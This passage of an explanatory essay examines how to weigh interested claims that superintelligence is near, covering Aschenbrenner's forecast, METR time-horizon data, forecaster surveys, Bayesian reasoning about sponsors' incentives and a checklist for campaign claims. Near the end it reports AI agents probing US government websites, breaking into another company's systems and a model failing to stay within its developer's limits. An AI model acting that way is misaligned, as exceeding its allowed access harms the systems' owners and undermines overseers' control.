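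In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). He expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027, with AI researchers better than any human by the end of 2027. These dates come from *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the article, he concedes in a note that he assumed the curve behind the automation figures rather than fitting it to data.

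The concession is to his credit, but it shows that the dates June and November 2027 reflect his assumptions about how quickly automation will speed up. If he had fitted a curve to several years of measurements, readers could check the fit and argue about whether the trend would continue.

Aschenbrenner has a large financial stake in the forecast. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He would lose a great deal if AI progress stalled, which gives him a reason to get the forecast right. But he can also profit if other investors believe him, before anyone knows whether he is right. After his letter circulated, shares in SharonAI, a small computing provider he favours, rose by more than 50% within days. His fund had held a stake in SharonAI worth more than $440 million at the end of September, according to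 NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*. However, he had addressed the letter to his investors, and a stock analyst posted it online.

### Trump's new name for AI

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he was renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and urged other countries to do the same. A week later he held a "Super Intelligence Luncheon" at the White House, where executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change but gave no sign it would use the name, according to an opinion column in The Jakarta Post.

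The columnist interprets the new name as a claim to rank, and Beijing's polite reply as a concession that Washington leads for now. Whatever Trump intended, he could just as easily have chosen the name if superintelligence were fifty years away, so it is not evidence about the timeline.

The White House's use of "superintelligence" makes advertisements harder to interpret. Researchers use the word for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, but the White House's usage covers chatbots and image generators that people already have. A sponsor could now write that America must win the race for superintelligence and mean only that Americans should sell more software, while many readers would still think of machines that outthink everyone.

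### Four claims in one message

After ChatGPT appeared, three ideas became popular together in Washington policy circles, according to Transformer: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. A campaign that uses these ideas to argue for a policy usually claims that superintelligence is near, that the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, that China is racing to build it, and that Washington should therefore do what the sponsor asks.

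Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that superintelligence is near, an ad's sponsor would need measurements of what AI can do, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a definition of superintelligence precise enough for everyone to agree when it had arrived. Insiders' confidence is weak evidence, though it counts for more if their earlier forecasts came true.

The claim about lasting advantage depends on whether a lead grows or shrinks. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the first US test in 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949. People who expect AI to be different think self-improving AI would keep widening the lead. That could happen, but Chinese companies have so far stayed about seven months behind American ones, partly by copying them. The claim would be more convincing if a leader's own models were speeding up its research while its rivals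 fell steadily further behind. The leader would also have to turn that lead into military or economic power before the others caught up.

China's government does not appear to be rushing to build superintelligence, though some Chinese companies say they want to. The government's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.

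Even if all three claims are true, they may not justify the sponsor's policy. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, and both want America to stay ahead of China. Yet Aschenbrenner concluded in 2024 that America should spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy, while Amodei concluded in 2026 that American companies should slow down. Someone who shared their timeline would still have to choose between these policies on other grounds, such as how quickly power stations could be built or how much more dangerous rushed development would be.

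An argument that depends on four plausible claims can still be unlikely to hold. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is near. If it is, she gives a 50% chance that the first to build it gains a lasting advantage. If that is also true, she gives a 50% chance that China is racing for it and, if it is, an 80% chance that the sponsor's policy would help. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%.

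Even a 10% chance of one country permanently dominating the world would justify doing a lot. People buy insurance against much less likely disasters, but they compare prices first. A reader who puts the chance at 10% should likewise ask what a proposed policy costs and whether something cheaper would protect the country as well. An advertisement that persuades her of one of the four claims, usually that China is close behind, can leave her feeling sure of them all.

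### What independent forecasts say

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measurements of the trend. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown almost sevenfold a year. The estimate from the old tasks was 165 days.

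In the spring METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, at 16 hours or more. The horizon would have to double a little over three times to reach a working month, about 167 hours. That would take about 15 months if it doubles every 131 days, or about two years if it doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated. On this rough projection, models will complete half of month-long software tasks between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

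This is very fast progress, and it makes the claim that superintelligence is near harder to dismiss than it was in 2017. But the measurements have serious limits. When METR changed its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, even though the models had not changed. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the method is least reliable for the newest models. METR also explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

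A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks. To conclude that superintelligence would follow, one must also argue that such models will speed up AI research enormously, a claim METR's task measurements don't test.

Analysts disagree about what comes next. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, estimates growth at about tenfold a year and gives a median of three years until AGI. It also forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. That share can't keep growing as fast once it is large.

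The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, close to METR's figure. This agreement provides less independent support than it seems to, because both estimates rely on METR's measure and would be wrong if that measure is misleading.

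*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, and it surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The typical panellist put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

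The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that wrote software better than any human but was a mediocre lawyer would not count, although it might already have transformed AI research. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

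In late July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was that the first "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. To be weakly general, a single system must pass tests that include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The general system must also do things like assemble a complicated model car.

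| Who and when | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Altman to Trump, January 2025 | AGI, undefined | By January 2029 |
| Aschenbrenner, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that can also handle physical objects | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly mental work | 2047, if before 2100 |
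| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Most of the difference between 2028 and 2032 on Metaculus comes from how the two questions define their terms, since many of the same people answered both. Definitions can't explain everything, because Altman promised something like what the experts expect, but decades sooner. Either he or the experts, or both, must be badly wrong about the speed of progress. The experts and Metaculus users also gave these answers before the autumn's new models came out.

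None of the independent forecasts in the table is about superintelligence, which would arrive no earlier than AGI. AGI within a few years is worth taking seriously because some people with nothing to sell expect it, but the evidence doesn't justify telling Congress that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 as if this were known. Aschenbrenner's date is at the early end of what informed people believe, and he has an unusually large financial interest in it.

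### How much an interested claim should change a reader's mind

A sponsor's interest affects how much a reader learns from its claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, that amount depends on how likely the sponsor would be to publish the claim if it were true, compared with if it were false.

Suppose 100 claims that superintelligence is near are made at different times, and 20 are true. A reader who knows only this should start with a 20% belief in any one of them. If a company that profits from such claims would publish 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, it would publish 18 true claims and 48 false ones. About 27% of the published claims would then be true, so seeing one advertised should raise the reader's belief only from 20% to about 27%.

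Now suppose the statement hurts the company, for example by frightening its investors. The company would publish it with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. It publishes 10 of the 20 true claims and 8 of the 80 false ones, so 10 of the 18 published claims are true, or about 56%. The reader's belief almost triples, even though the company is less likely to publish a true claim than in the first case. The increase depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The company is now five times as likely to publish a true claim as a false one, compared with 1.5 times in the first case.

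Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence that it is true. Once a company has paid for a slogan, it will probably use it again, whether or not it is true. If the company repeats the claim with probability 0.95 when it is true and 0.94 when it is false, a second advertisement should raise a reader's confidence only from 27.3% to 27.5%. Someone who mistakenly treated ten advertisements as ten separate pieces of evidence would end up more than 93% sure. Repetition also makes a claim feel familiar, and people easily mistake familiarity for truth.

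A second company with the same incentives would add more evidence if it had reached its conclusion independently. With the same numbers, its claim would raise the reader's estimate from 27% to 36%. But influencers who read from one agency's script, or groups that share a funder, count as one source no matter how many there are.

Silence can also be evidence. If the company in the example stayed quiet, the reader's belief should fall from 20% to about 6%, because a company that had such a profitable claim would nearly always have made it. Real silences are harder to interpret. Alexandr Wang's letter to Trump did not mention superintelligence, but he may have thought officials would find AI adoption easier to support.

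Choosing the probabilities is difficult, but a reader can look at how the sponsor has responded when it was wrong or was asked for evidence. Altman's 2017 warning is a reason to think he would sometimes make a claim about China without good evidence. But it is one case, and it concerned a Chinese program rather than AI progress, which he knows far more about.

### Warnings and denials

The method would be useless if it led readers to ignore everyone with a stake in the outcome, because such people are often right. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted in 2024 that companies would spend vast sums on chips, data centres and power, and he made a fortune betting on it. A reader who dismissed his essay because he ran a hedge fund would have missed one of the better economic forecasts of the decade.

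Warnings of danger can also serve a company's interests. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power to customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower AI development and acknowledges that such warnings get Anthropic accused of hype and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. A slower pace tends to favor whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal.

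Aschenbrenner wrote that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. He thinks Anthropic could earn at a rate of $420 billion a year by the end of 2027 even under heavy restrictions, about five times its rate in October 2026. Without restrictions he expects up to $1.2 trillion, so they would cost Anthropic most of the growth he thinks possible. On those figures, Amodei's call to slow down is mostly against his company's interest, though a slowdown would be far from ruinous.

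People who deny that AGI is near also have interests. If AGI is decades away, the argument for keeping advanced chips from China is much weaker, and companies such as Nvidia can sell more of them. But Nvidia's customers buy chips partly because they expect AI to become extraordinarily capable, so Nvidia gains when investors believe in rapid progress and when officials do not believe that one country can win decisively. Aschenbrenner's forecast would hurt Nvidia in the longer run if it came true, since he expects self-improving AI to erode the company's advantage in chip design within a few years.

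The White House advisers who called imminent AGI a distraction were also defending their existing policy of spreading American technology as widely as possible. That is no more reason to reject their view than Anthropic's business is to reject Amodei's. Here too, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely they would be to say this if AGI were near, compared with how likely if it were not.

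### What costly acts show

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no security incident had caused it. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on later models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers.

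OpenAI had also stopped work, though under more pressure. In September it paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

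Such acts are better evidence of a company's beliefs than advertisements are, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have less reason to accept the harm to its business. Competition was fierce that autumn, and a six-week delay could let a rival release a better model first. Talk of slowing down also hurt AI shares, which fell sharply in October, partly because of investors' worries about a slowdown, which Amodei and Altman had fuelled.

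Anthropic's delay cost it less than six weeks of revenue, because it kept selling its existing models and only postponed the income from a new one. Its reputation for caution also helps it recruit. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people who joined the company came because of some responsible practice, and skilled researchers are among the scarcest things an AI company needs. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The blogger thezvi, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

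OpenAI could have had other reasons for its pauses. Its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and politicians were investigating. A company in that position might stop work to limit legal trouble even if its executives thought superintelligence was decades away.

These acts also don't establish that superintelligence is near. OpenAI's pause is good evidence that its agents were hard to control, but a system can get out of a test environment without being smarter than people, just as a computer virus can spread without being intelligent. Anthropic's delay is evidence that Amodei sincerely expects very powerful AI soon, but sincere people can be wrong. People who expect superintelligence are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it, so agreement among those companies' employees is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people chosen at random.

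### Checking one campaign sentence

On its website opposing SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz warned that the California bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The same checks work for most claims of this kind.

1. Decide what would make the claim true. "Take the lead" could refer to the best models, to sales or to military use, and the sentence gives no date. Chinese open-weight models have since overtaken American ones in downloads, and American companies still make the best models, so the claim could look right or wrong depending on the measure.
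2. Separate the four claims. The sentence asserts only that a policy would help China. It takes for granted that there is one race and that losing the lead would be hard to reverse, and it offers no evidence that powerful AI is near.
3. Estimate whether the sponsor would have published it anyway. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and opposes most AI regulation, so it would probably have used the argument whether or not the bill would have helped China. The claim should barely move a reader who started at 20%.
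4. Find someone with different interests who knows the subject. Anthropic worries about China at least as much as Andreessen Horowitz does, and the bill would have applied to its models. It asked for changes to the bill, and got many of them, instead of warning that the bill would hand China the lead.
5. Look for a cost to the speaker. A website is cheap, and defeating the bill would have saved the firm's companies money.
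6. Compare the prediction with later events. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can test the prediction directly. California passed a lighter law in 2025, and American companies still led by about six or seven months in late 2026. The test is weak because the lighter law demanded less.
7. Ask whether the policy makes sense without the claim. Newsom explained his veto without mentioning China. Someone could share his objections, and oppose the bill, without believing anything about China.
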